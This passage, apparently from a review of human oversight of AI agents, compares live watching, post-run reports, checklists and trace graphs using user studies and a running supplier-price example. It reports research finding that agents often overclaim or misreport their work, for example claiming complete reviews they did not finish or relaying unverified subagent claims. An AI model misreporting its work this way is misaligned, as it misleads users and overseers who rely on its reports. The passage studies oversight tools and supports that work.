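The strongest reason to watch live is that some errors are much easier to stop than to repair. In *ResearStudio*, Yang and Weng (2025) criticise research agents that run in a "fire-and-forget" mode, in which users cannot correct errors or add their own knowledge until the end. If the supplier team could place orders, a buyer who saw the old price list on the screen could stop the run before the purchase. Stopping is useful even if the agents can't be corrected, because it saves the time the rest of the run would take and prevents further actions.

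A person can get this benefit without reading the whole stream. According to OpenAI's report on the July incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), if the company's automated monitoring of reasoning text had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The alert would have given people a reason to look at a particular moment in the stream.

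People may also pay closer attention if they take part in the work. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which researchers plan and carry out tasks together with an agent. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, the system let them steer the agent without becoming harder to use, and seven researchers then used it for a week on real tasks. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues) reports from a user study that people can effectively inspect and refine a multi-agent plan at intermediate stages, but that the effort is worthwhile only for some combinations of control and risk. Because both studies are about steering, they support giving people decisions to make during a run more than giving them a conversation to watch.

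Watching can also teach people how a system works. Some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants had a sense of what their agents usually got right and wrong, which helped them decide how much detail to put into a plan. A buyer who has seen the researcher agent take the first price list it finds will know to ask for dates next time. To learn this, people may only need to watch the first few runs of a new team, and to watch again after a major change to its models or instructions.

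Finally, visibility may deter careless use. An employee who knows that a manager can open any session may be more likely to check an agent's emails to suppliers before they are sent. Microsoft's access rules allow this supervision, but the documentation includes no measurements of whether supervision changes behaviour. Deterrence does not require live viewing, because a stored record could have the same effect if employees expect a manager to open it.

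## Reports and checklists written after the run

A reviewer who did not watch a run usually starts by reading a *post-run report*, which is any account of the finished run written for a reader, from a two-line message to a page of findings with links into the trace. There are three kinds, which differ in where their content comes from.

An agent's *own account*, usually the last message of the run, describes what the agent or its team did. Separate software produces a *trace-based report* from the recorded messages, tool calls and results. A *checklist*, based on the task, lists what must be true for the result to be right and marks each item as met, not met or unknown.

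For the carton shortlist, they might look like this:

| Report | Possible content | Does it expose the old price? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own account | "I looked up prices on the suppliers' websites and ranked three suppliers. The checker has confirmed the table." | No |
| Trace-based report | The researcher opened a price list dated last year and copied the first supplier's price. The checker compared the table with the notes and opened no websites. | Yes, if the software includes the date and the buyer sees why it matters |
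| Checklist | Three suppliers: met. Ranked by price: met. Prices valid today: unknown. Assumption: the list on the website still applies. | Yes, if someone thought to ask for valid prices and the software did not take the researcher's word for them |

The agents' own account contains no false statement, but the buyer still gets the wrong price. The trace-based report can show the date of the list but not the new price, because the agents never saw it. The checklist could make matters worse if the software relied on the researcher's notes, because it might mark the prices as valid and give the buyer less reason to check them.

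### What agents write about their own work

An agent's own account leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with the logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions by real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. A summary has to omit a lot, since a complete one would be as long as the log. Messages left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse message was not a useful warning of problems.

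The messages also tended to drift towards the agent's original plan. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ to sequences of six kinds of action, such as reading, writing and executing. They then calculated

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|},$$

where $|R|$ is the number of actions in the report and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests, then skips the tests but reports all three steps. The plan contains the whole report and the log contains two thirds of it, so the score is 1/3. A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than the work.

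The median score was zero, but scores tended to be higher when an agent had strayed further from its plan (rank correlation 0.55). An agent's own account may therefore be least reliable when the agent had to improvise, as the researcher did if it couldn't find this year's price list. The measure is coarse because most reports contain few claims, and it covers only the order of steps, not whether the claimed outcomes are true.

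*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) did check whether the claims were true, by comparing 435 reports from the same collection of sessions with the records of the work. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they could support, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. The developers had all agreed to log their work on public code, so the rate inside companies may differ.

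Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version. The carton price is the same sort of error, because the price list was real evidence, but of last year's prices.

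Clearing up such a claim took an average of four more messages from the user and 13 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took less than six minutes. These figures cover only the errors that users noticed.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents' accounts of their own work under controlled conditions. They asked agents based on twelve models to review collections of files, for example for security problems or errors in mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files were short enough for every model to take in, and a file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, falsely claiming a complete review in 52.8% and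 not mentioning the gap in 27.5%.

These false claims hid real failures. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had seen at least part of every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, but their readers knew that the review was unfinished.

In another 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the main agent to use subagents. With subagents, more of the reviews covered every file, but the reporting didn't improve. When a review with subagents was incomplete, the report failed to disclose this in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. One possible reason is that the main agent passes on claims it hasn't checked. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, the model "can relay claims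 from subagents to users without verifying them". The planner in the supplier example does this when it repeats the checker's confirmation.

These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues made their five tasks demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also did not test GPT-6 Astra or later models.

*AgentSWE* (2026) has coding agents build and modify other agents. In 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered an agent, the delivered agent made a claim about its work that the records contradicted. In another task, a model received feedback that its web-research agent had no matching citations. One round later, the model described the agent as complete and validated, with all citations resolving.

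The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for training AI models that would match a recent human invention the agents had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents' write-ups overstated their results. The 15% figure came from a separate measurement, and many reviewers of agents' work have no comparable measurement.

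Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may lead models to claim work they haven't done. A more tedious task takes more effort to complete, but claiming to have completed it takes no extra effort. If the people or programs that grade a model in training can't tell whether it did the work, they may reward a convincing false claim and mark down an honest admission. The study did not test this explanation.

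### Reports built from the trace

A more reliable report might come from software that reads the trace. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, describe such a system. It first splits the user's request into requirements that it can assess separately. At each step of the run, a language model then proposes answers to three questions about each requirement:

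- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
- Does the agent's own text support it?
- Does something that came back from a tool or website support it?

Each "yes" must point to a specific place in the trace, and ordinary software discards any that don't. The combination of answers determines the requirement's label. For example, "ungrounded" means the agent treats a requirement as settled with no evidence of either kind, and "missed external evidence" means a tool returned the answer but the agent proceeded as if it hadn't. Finally, a language model turns the labelled steps into a readable account without going back to the raw trace.

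In the supplier example, the requirement "find this supplier's price" would get the label "externally grounded" because the researcher copied the price from a real price list, so the buyer would see no problem. If the requirement were "find the price valid today", last year's list should not count as support. But if the researcher's notes call the price current, the label could be "self-grounded", meaning only the agent's own text supports the claim. Vineis and colleagues count this as agreement between behaviour and evidence, but a reviewer would do better to treat the claim as an open question.

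The careful procedure made the reports much more accurate. Human annotators worked through 32 traces to establish what a correct report should contain. The system's reports reproduced 82% of that content on average, compared with 6% when the same language model filled in the same form in one go. A requirement counted as wrong if any detail was wrong. People gave a positive overall rating to 97% of the system's readable accounts, compared with 31% of those the model wrote straight from the trace. They judged 46% of the accounts written straight from the trace to be unfaithful to it.

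Just asking a language model to summarise a log is therefore risky, at least with the small model in this experiment. A stronger model might narrow the gap. The experiment covered only question-answering tasks. The system can explain only what the trace contains, and it is designed not to judge whether the agent's answer is correct, so someone who reads a faithful account of the supplier run could still choose the wrong supplier.

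As a simpler improvement, Yang and colleagues propose that each claim come with the version it concerns, the conditions under which it was checked, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. For the shortlist, this could read, "The price comes from the supplier's list for last year and has not been checked against a current quote." They also warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, because the safest report would then be one that claims almost nothing. A good correction still reports the work that the agent actually did.

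### Three studies with Magentic-UI

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether a better report helps people judge a run, which none of the studies above did. They ran three studies with twelve participants each, all of whom worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for overseeing an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts, take over the browser during the run and approve actions that are hard to reverse. The screen shows a text trace with summaries of groups of actions, next to a live view of the browser and saved screenshots. The final answer appears with a summary of how the agent reached it.

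In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with this ordinary display. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the results were wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and the ten of twelve aquarium-pass attempts described earlier. The errors were small but mattered. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

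In the aquarium task, the agent also made a hidden assumption that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the software prompted them about it and one because they happened to be watching then. Many participants looked mainly at the final result, or examined the trace only if the result seemed odd. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

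The next study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A *flowchart* showed the main actions in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with each requirement ticked or unticked. Each participant used each design to judge two wrong answers and one right answer, and could also open the full trace.

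| Design | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants did best with the requirements and assumptions, but the comparison is weak. Each design had its own tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the errors were to find. With 23 judgements of wrong answers per design, the gap between 39% and 65% is six judgements. For four of the six wrong answers, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgement, so participants could be right without finding an error. Participants also took the longest with the requirements and assumptions, and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations.

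On average, participants liked the display of requirements and assumptions best and the ordinary trace least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, the ordinary trace came first.

The final study, described earlier for its effect on confidence, was better controlled. Its interface combined the full trace with requirements, assumptions and a short citation summary. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

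| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

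Participants who spotted an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but the interval around that estimate includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. The effect on accuracy is just as uncertain.

With the ordinary trace, participants were on average 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. This makes the two rows on confidence more worrying together than separately, because reviewers often use their own doubt to decide what to check again. The averages for missed errors appear to rest on only 11 judgements per display, so a larger study would need to confirm the pattern.

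### Why a convincing report can mislead

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues trace much of the misplaced trust to processes that look reasonable. When participants in the design comparison accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had taken sensible steps. One believed an answer because the agent's steps "seem logical". A flowchart may encourage this reasoning because it shows the order of the steps but hides how well the agent carried them out. In the supplier run, "look up prices, rank suppliers, check table" is a perfectly good process. (The finding concerns this hand-made flowchart and may not apply to more detailed graphs.)

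The presence of evidence also reassured people. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the display showed a source for every point they could think of, and some did not open all the screenshots behind a claim. In the final study, nine of the twelve participants checked parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and participants missed errors elsewhere in the process. Similarly, a buyer might confirm that the three carton prices are in ascending order and feel reassured about them even though they are out of date.

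Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have added to the effect, because wrongly ticked requirements are so visible that they could raise confidence. One participant remarked that the system seemed "100% confident" with its tick marks. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare versions with and without ticks. The hand-made annotations repeated the agent's account, so some ticks may have been false. Software that checked each requirement against outside evidence could avoid this.

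The test may have hidden a benefit of the new interface, because participants had free access to the web and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. Reviewers who only skim might gain more from a good checklist than the participants did, or they might accept its ticks without checking further.

### What reports are good for

Despite these results, the case for some kind of report is strong. Few people will read a 7,000-word log to check one answer, and in the first study, people who used the ordinary display missed important errors. A report can direct a reader's limited attention to the parts that matter. Participants in the final study valued being able to go straight from a requirement to the relevant part of the trace, and one said an annotation had pointed out a detail they might have missed.

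A report can also show the agent's assumptions. During the aquarium task, most participants never learned that the agent had made a choice about residency. A line such as "Assumes that the family does not live in Washington" would have shown all of them that choice. Being asked about every such choice during the run would be tiring, and many choices come up only after the work has started. A list at the end lets the agent continue and gives the person a chance to object.

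This matters most where the right answer depends on what the person wants. The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. A participant who received five of six suitable recipes considered that good enough. The agents could not have settled these questions by doing more checks.

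A report can also show what the agent failed to find. A trace lists actions, so missing information is hard to see in it. One participant preferred the requirements and assumptions for this reason, and felt that the other designs showed confidence "when there really wasn't any". The later interface therefore separated unknown requirements from contradicted ones, which need different follow-up. For example, the user needs to phone the supplier if no current price was found, but needs a new ranking if the current price is higher.

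Even then, some gaps remain hidden. Participants worried that the agent had overlooked better sources, and a report on the sources it used can't rule that out. Two were suspicious when the interface listed few or no assumptions, which is sensible because the software may have missed some.

How much a checklist protects the reviewer also depends on who writes it. If the agents write the requirements, they can leave out the same question they overlooked during the work. Several participants wanted to add or change requirements themselves. The buyer could add "each price must be valid this quarter" before the run, and the software could leave that item open until someone supplies a dated source. Other AI systems could help check the work, but they would need evidence beyond the first team's notes.

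Yang and colleagues suggest that someone who receives only a finished report should match the check to the type of claim. If the claim is that the work is complete, the reviewer should ask which required outcomes the agent has established, and under what conditions. When a report cites evidence, the reviewer should ask whether it belongs to the source and version in question. Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on claims that determine what people accept or build on. In the shortlist, that claim is the price that puts a supplier first, and the buyer should ask whether the price list it came from still applies.

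## The finished run shown as a graph or in layers

A *graph* of the finished run can show the buyer how the old price got from the supplier's website into the ranking, whereas a checklist can only show which facts about the shortlist to verify. In the graph, steps are boxes, or *nodes*, joined by arrows, or *edges*, usually where one step used what another produced. A *layered summary* has a similar purpose, but it starts with the plan and lets the reader move from there to single steps and then to the raw record.

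### What a chronological log hides

A log lists events in the order they happened. Suppose the researcher copies a price in message 12 and the planner ranks the suppliers in message 40. The ranking depends on message 12, but the reader has to notice and remember that. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, distinguishes logs, which record what happened, from graphs, which show what depended on what.

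For *DiLLS* (2026), Sheng, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight people who build agent teams about how they look for faults. All eight found it tiring to form an overview from the log. Some took notes and rebuilt the plan by hand. Others had to work out whether the agents had followed the plan, because the log didn't record this. One pointed out that a failed step may not matter if a later step makes up for it, so a reader has to consider the two together even when they are far apart.

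Graphs are also much shorter than logs. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) converted the logs of 3,973 coding-agent runs, which averaged 35,664 lines, into graphs averaging about 35 nodes. The length of a log was a poor guide to how much had happened. With the model Claude 4, runs in the agent program OpenHands averaged 2,004 lines and 60 nodes, while runs in another program, SWE-agent, averaged 144,587 lines and 46 nodes. A graph this compact omits nearly all of the log, so the reviewer depends on the software to keep the important parts.

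The arrows mean different things in different systems. *TraceView* (2026) splits each step of a coding agent into a thought, an action and a result, and draws arrows only within a step or between neighbouring steps. This shows the agent's path but would not connect distant messages, such as 12 and 40. *AgentTrails* (2026) looks in the log for evidence that one step used another's output, however far apart they are. There is not yet a set of known correct graphs to test its results against, and its makers have not tried it on very long traces.

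In the supplier example, a dependency graph would have arrows from the price list to the researcher's notes, from the notes to the table, and from the table to the ranking. The checker's step would have arrows from the notes and the table but none from a website, so the buyer could see that nobody had compared the prices with an outside source. The buyer would have to open a node to see the date of the price list.

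An *error of structure* is a missing, unnecessary or misplaced step or connection. An *error of detail* is a wrong value or judgement inside a correctly placed step. The old price is an error of detail, while the check that let it through had an error of structure.

### How Trace2Flow builds a graph

Wu and colleagues built the graph display Trace2Flow for *From Review to Reuse*. It imitates the diagrams of workflow-automation tools such as n8n, in which people connect ready-made operations ("read file", "filter", "send message") without writing much code. After the agent finishes a task in an ordinary chat window, the user clicks a button and the software translates the recorded run into such a diagram in three stages.

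1. **Grounding.** The software goes through the trace and matches the tool calls that matter for the task to operations it knows. For each match it keeps the expected inputs and outputs and an example of the output that the agent actually received. The result is a catalogue of operations that the graph may contain.
2. **Generation.** A language model reads the user's request, the trace and the catalogue, and writes an intermediate description of the run. It decides which operations belong in the description, how to configure them and how data passes between them. If a step that lists files has the name "list_1", a later step can name "list_1.files" as its input.
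3. **Compilation.** Ordinary software turns the description into nodes and arrows. The reference to "list_1.files" becomes an arrow between the two steps. The software checks that every step mentioned exists and that each output suits the step receiving it. If a check fails, the model gets the error and one more attempt.

The user can then open any node to see its inputs, settings and outputs, rerun that step, or change the graph and rerun all of it.

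The checks in the last stage establish that the graph is consistent and can run, but not that it matches what the agent did. The model that writes the description has also read the request, so it could draw a connection that the user asked for but the agent never made, such as an arrow from a website to the checker in the supplier run. This would hide the kind of error that the graph should reveal.

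Wu and colleagues improved and then validated the translation on the same tasks they later used in their study, so they had reason to trust the graphs that participants saw. It is unclear how often the software would misrepresent an unfamiliar run.

### What twenty users found with it

The study had 20 participants aged 18 to 32, all of whom used AI agents at least weekly. Seven had recently built or edited an automated workflow. Each participant took part in two or three sessions. Of the 46 sessions, half were with the graph and half without. In each session, the participant read a workplace scenario and the request to the agent, watched a replay of the run, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Without the graph, participants could see the request, a progress checklist and the finished output.

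Participants understood the run better with the graph. They recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, and 84% of its tools, compared with 66%. They answered 82% of the questions about the process correctly, compared with 57%. They also rated their own understanding higher, at 4.47 out of 5 compared with 3.88.

They also judged the run correctly more often with the graph, in 15 of 23 sessions compared with 7 of 23 without it. In the study's statistical model, which accounts for differences between tasks and participants, the estimated odds of a correct judgement were about 14 times higher with the graph. The reported standard error implies a range of about 2 to 100 times, so the direction of the effect is far more certain than its size.

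The results differed widely by task:

| Task and error | Kind of error | Correct without the graph | Correct with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen three CVs: the agent accepted a fictional place as European | Detail | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Sort news articles: the relevant and irrelevant groups went to each other's destination | Structure | 1 of 6 (17%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| List books: no step saved the non-fiction books to a third sheet | Structure | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
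| Add new customer reviews: the agent read the stored reviews but did not use them to filter out old ones | Structure | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

Across the three structural errors, participants judged correctly in 5 of 17 sessions without the graph and 12 of 17 with it. For the error of detail, the gain was one session. The graph showed the CV evaluation step in its proper place, but participants still had to realise that the town didn't exist.

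Even structural errors were not always easy to see. In the book task, one participant noticed two branches that wrote to sheets and concluded that a third was missing. In the review task, two steps were present but the connection between them was missing, and four of six participants overlooked this.

The way people used the graph also mattered. Wu and colleagues coded the screen recordings for what participants had looked at:

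| What the participant did | Correct without the graph | Correct with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| No observable check | 0 of 3 | – |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 | – |
| Looked only at the graph | – | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at the output and the graph separately | – | 4 of 8 |
| Compared sources with each other | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 |

Participants compared sources by, for example, checking the output against the request, or rerunning a step and comparing its result with the final one. Across both conditions, participants who did this were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the output often checked that something was there, but not whether it was correct. One saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the sheet, and assumed that the screening had worked. However, participants chose how to review, so those who compared sources may have been more careful or had easier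 tasks.

Because every run contained an error, a reviewer who rejected everything without looking would have been right in all 46 sessions. Part of the improvement may therefore come from suspicion, since a diagram full of unfamiliar boxes could make people doubt good runs too. The interviews suggest that suspicion does not explain all of the improvement. Among participants who found the errors in tasks where the graph's structure revealed them, 70% said the graph had helped them notice.

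Participants still accepted a wrong run in 8 of 23 sessions with the graph. Wu and colleagues did not report how confident participants were in those sessions, so it is unclear whether the graph also made people more confident when they missed errors.

After each review, participants carried out a similar task, such as screening the same CVs for another job. In the graph condition, they edited the graph and ran it again. In the other condition, they wrote a new request and could refer to the old one. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the graph and 13 of 23 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Editing the graph took slightly longer (6 minutes 12 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 24 seconds), and participants found the two methods about equally difficult. With so few sessions, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction.

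Nine participants preferred to edit the graph, six preferred the request, and five said it depended. The graph suited small local changes, such as adding one branch, while the request suited changes throughout the task. Six of the seven people with workflow experience preferred the graph, but only three of the other thirteen did. Some of the others hesitated to change modules they did not understand. The follow-up tasks all kept most of the original process, the kind of change for which a graph should be most convenient.

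### Layers for a team of agents

Trace2Flow's participants reviewed the work of one agent, whereas Sheng and colleagues designed DiLLS for teams of agents with an orchestrator. The top layer of DiLLS is a table of the team's successive plans. Each plan lists its actions with their status (completed, failed or not started), the agents involved, and markers that show whether each operation made progress. A warning sign between two plans opens an explanation of why the first one failed. The reader can then open the operations within an action, each with a short summary of its result, and then the full log of one operation.

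DiLLS obtains some of this information, which is not in an ordinary log, by prompting the agents to assess their own progress, and a language model summarises the operations. The top layer therefore has the same weaknesses as agents' accounts of their own work. In the supplier run, the actions "look up prices", "rank suppliers" and "check table" could all have the status "completed", and the buyer would have no reason to check the lower layers.

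Twelve developers used DiLLS to find faults in runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft team with an orchestrator and four specialised agents. Each had 20 minutes with one run in DiLLS and 20 minutes with another in a version that showed only the chronological log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. The gains were clearest for two structural errors, unsuitable plans and skipped actions. Their confidence in their findings was 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log, and they found the work less demanding with DiLLS.

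There was no answer key, so it is unclear whether the additional failures were real or the additional confidence was justified. Sheng and colleagues did ask participants to point to evidence for each failure, and they measured agreement among the three people who examined each run in each condition. With DiLLS, all three reported 58% of the failures, compared with 20% with the log. The higher agreement may not mean the failures were real, because all three DiLLS users saw the same summary with the same actions marked as failed, and a wrong mark could have misled all three.

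One participant did notice that such a mark was wrong. After a change of plan, the agents found the same article as before and again didn't get the information they needed from it, yet they counted this as progress. The participant opened the details and concluded that the agents had not taken the results of the earlier plan into account. The layers helped because the participant could get from the agents' assessment to the record of their work in one click.

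All four runs had ended in a wrong answer, and the participants had to diagnose them. The supplier's buyer, by contrast, doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

### Cards, branches and a separate monitor

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) present VibeTrace, which they built for coding agents. It relies less on what agents write about themselves and records actions such as reading a file, changing code or running a command. It divides the run into cards, one for each subtask or subagent. On a card, every action is a node with an icon for its type. Larger nodes represent actions that took longer, a node's opacity shows how much text the model processed, and failed actions are red. If the user sends the agent back to an earlier step with new instructions, the new attempt appears as a branch next to the old one.

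Yan and colleagues tested the display with 20 people who had used coding agents. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Each question covered an excerpt from a different run. Participants saw half of the excerpts in VibeTrace and half in the ordinary text display of OpenCode, the agent program on which VibeTrace runs. They answered 95% correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the text, and took an average of 44.0 seconds instead of 99.7.

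Unlike the DiLLS study, this one had questions with known right answers, and both displays came from the same runs. It is good evidence that people read a run faster and more accurately when the software arranges it well. However, the researchers wrote the questions and may have favoured things that their display makes visible. Participants also knew what to look for, whereas a reviewer has to think of the question first.

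A red node is a useful place to start, but it doesn't show whether the failure mattered. In a later trial with eight experienced users, one participant had an agent compare two ways of building a chat interface and present the comparison as a web page. The graph showed three red nodes. The first was a search that the website refused because of too many requests. The next searches worked, so this failure did no harm. The other two appeared because the agent didn't have permission to write files, so it couldn't produce the page. No node in the supplier run would be red, because every tool call there succeeded.

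VibeTrace also turns users' corrections into written instructions for later runs. Yan and colleagues tested this on 20 coding tasks, with a test program in place of the user. The share of tasks solved rose from 65% to 68%, but repeated trials under the same conditions varied by about as much.

In *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second agent, the monitor, draws the graph. A scientific agent does the research and reports each finished subtask to the monitor, which writes a node with a description, the files produced and the earlier nodes it depends on. Ordinary software then rejects nodes that refer to missing steps or would create a circular dependency, and nobody can change a node once the software has added it. The graph grows during the run and remains available afterwards.

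Five experts tried the system on seven research tasks, mostly in neuroscience, and checked its graphs. They judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 edges correct. The monitor sometimes left out an early step on which later experiments depended, or failed to connect every experiment to the final report. After a long run, it sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, so that independent experiments looked like a sequence. Missing edges would not have lowered the score if the experts counted only the edges shown.

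The monitor also receives only what the working agent reports. Late reports usually arrived with the next report, but a subtask that the agent never mentioned would be missing from the graph. A reviewer could then wrongly conclude that the agent had not done the subtask.

The experts rated the graph's usability at 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.51 for reading the dialogue, logs and code. That comparison deserves little weight because the experts seem to have estimated how much worse the logs were instead of rating them separately. Each of the seven scores behind the lower figure is exactly 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 times the graph's score for the same task, and one of them is 0.8, although the scale starts at 1. The graph received its lowest usability rating, 2 out of 5, on the task with the most nodes, 23. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their display cannot collapse a graph with hundreds of nodes.

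### Starting from a claim

Most graphs follow the run forwards, from the request to the result. A reviewer with a finished shortlist may prefer to start with a statement such as "this supplier is the cheapest" and ask what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system for this. Its typed edges record that a step *uses* a file and *produces* a table, a result is *checked by* a test, and a finding *supports* a claim. The reader follows these edges backwards from the claim and opens the files and commands they lead to.

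For the shortlist, the path would run from the claim to the table, then to the researcher's notes, and then to last year's price list. The buyer would reach the decisive document in three steps and could read its date. The graph would also have a "checked by" edge to the checker's comparison. That edge would be accurate but could reassure a hurried buyer, because it wouldn't show how little the check covered.

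One of the two worked examples shows how the path can reveal what a check covered. An agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, and its first version passed the tests. The agent then looked up how similar functions treat missing nodes, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final message mentions one passing test run, but the graph shows which test covered the original function and which covered the safeguard.

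LEDGER separates recorded material from interpretation. Fixed rules extract the messages, tool calls and results from the session, and a language model groups them into steps and chooses the graph's edges. Kim and colleagues warn that the model's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. Reviewers can inspect the records behind the graph, which helps them tell an agent's error from an error in the graph. Kim and colleagues have not tested the system with users.

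### Showing what the agent decided against

A dependency graph shows only what the agent did, but what it could have done instead is sometimes more important. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for research agents that work unattended for an hour or more by drawing the run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with its stated reasons. Each step links to its papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings, which the user can arrange as a list, timeline, table, graph, clusters or two-axis plot.

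In the supplier run, the tree might show that the researcher considered asking for a current quote but ruled it out because the website already had a price. A buyer who sees that branch would know what was uncertain and what to do next. The branch would appear only if the researcher had mentioned the option, and the stated reason could differ from the actual one, as with any other reasoning text.

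Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on their own questions, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each. The ordinary workspace contained the same information, including the rejected directions, but as running text. On a seven-point scale, participants' median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. The median workload was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. Three participants found it easier to stay oriented in the ordinary workspace.

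These are all self-ratings, and Suh and colleagues say the ratings do not establish better verification. The study shows that people feel they understand a run better when the software lays out its decisions, even if they had access to the same facts before. In a later week of free use, however, one participant had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, until the tree revealed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended data.

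### Why did the flowchart do so badly?

These results seem to conflict with those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants recognised the fewest wrong answers when they used a flowchart. Differences between the studies could explain much of the apparent conflict.

The two papers may have tested different kinds of errors. Three of the four errors in Wu and colleagues' tasks changed the shape of the graph. The errors that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues described from their first study, such as an estimated youth price or a cart with two items instead of three, would leave a flowchart looking normal. If the errors in their flowchart comparison were similar, the flowchart probably did little to help people find them. This explanation fits the small gain on the fictional town, but that was one task with six participants in each condition.

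The two diagrams were also tested against different alternatives. Wu and colleagues compared a graph with a chat window that showed no tool results, so the graph gave participants more information as well as structure. Any readable list of the agent's actions might have produced some of the improvement. The flowchart was compared with two other summaries, and participants could open the full trace in every case, so it could come last and still be better than a bare answer. The Atlas and VibeTrace studies come closer to isolating the effect of the arrangement, because the conditions they compared had the same underlying material, but neither had participants decide whether to accept a finished result.

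The flowchart's nodes listed the main actions in order, while Trace2Flow let people open a step, see its input and output data, and run it again. Participants who looked only at the graph never judged a run correctly, but there were only two such sessions. A diagram that gives no access to the evidence may encourage people to look no further.

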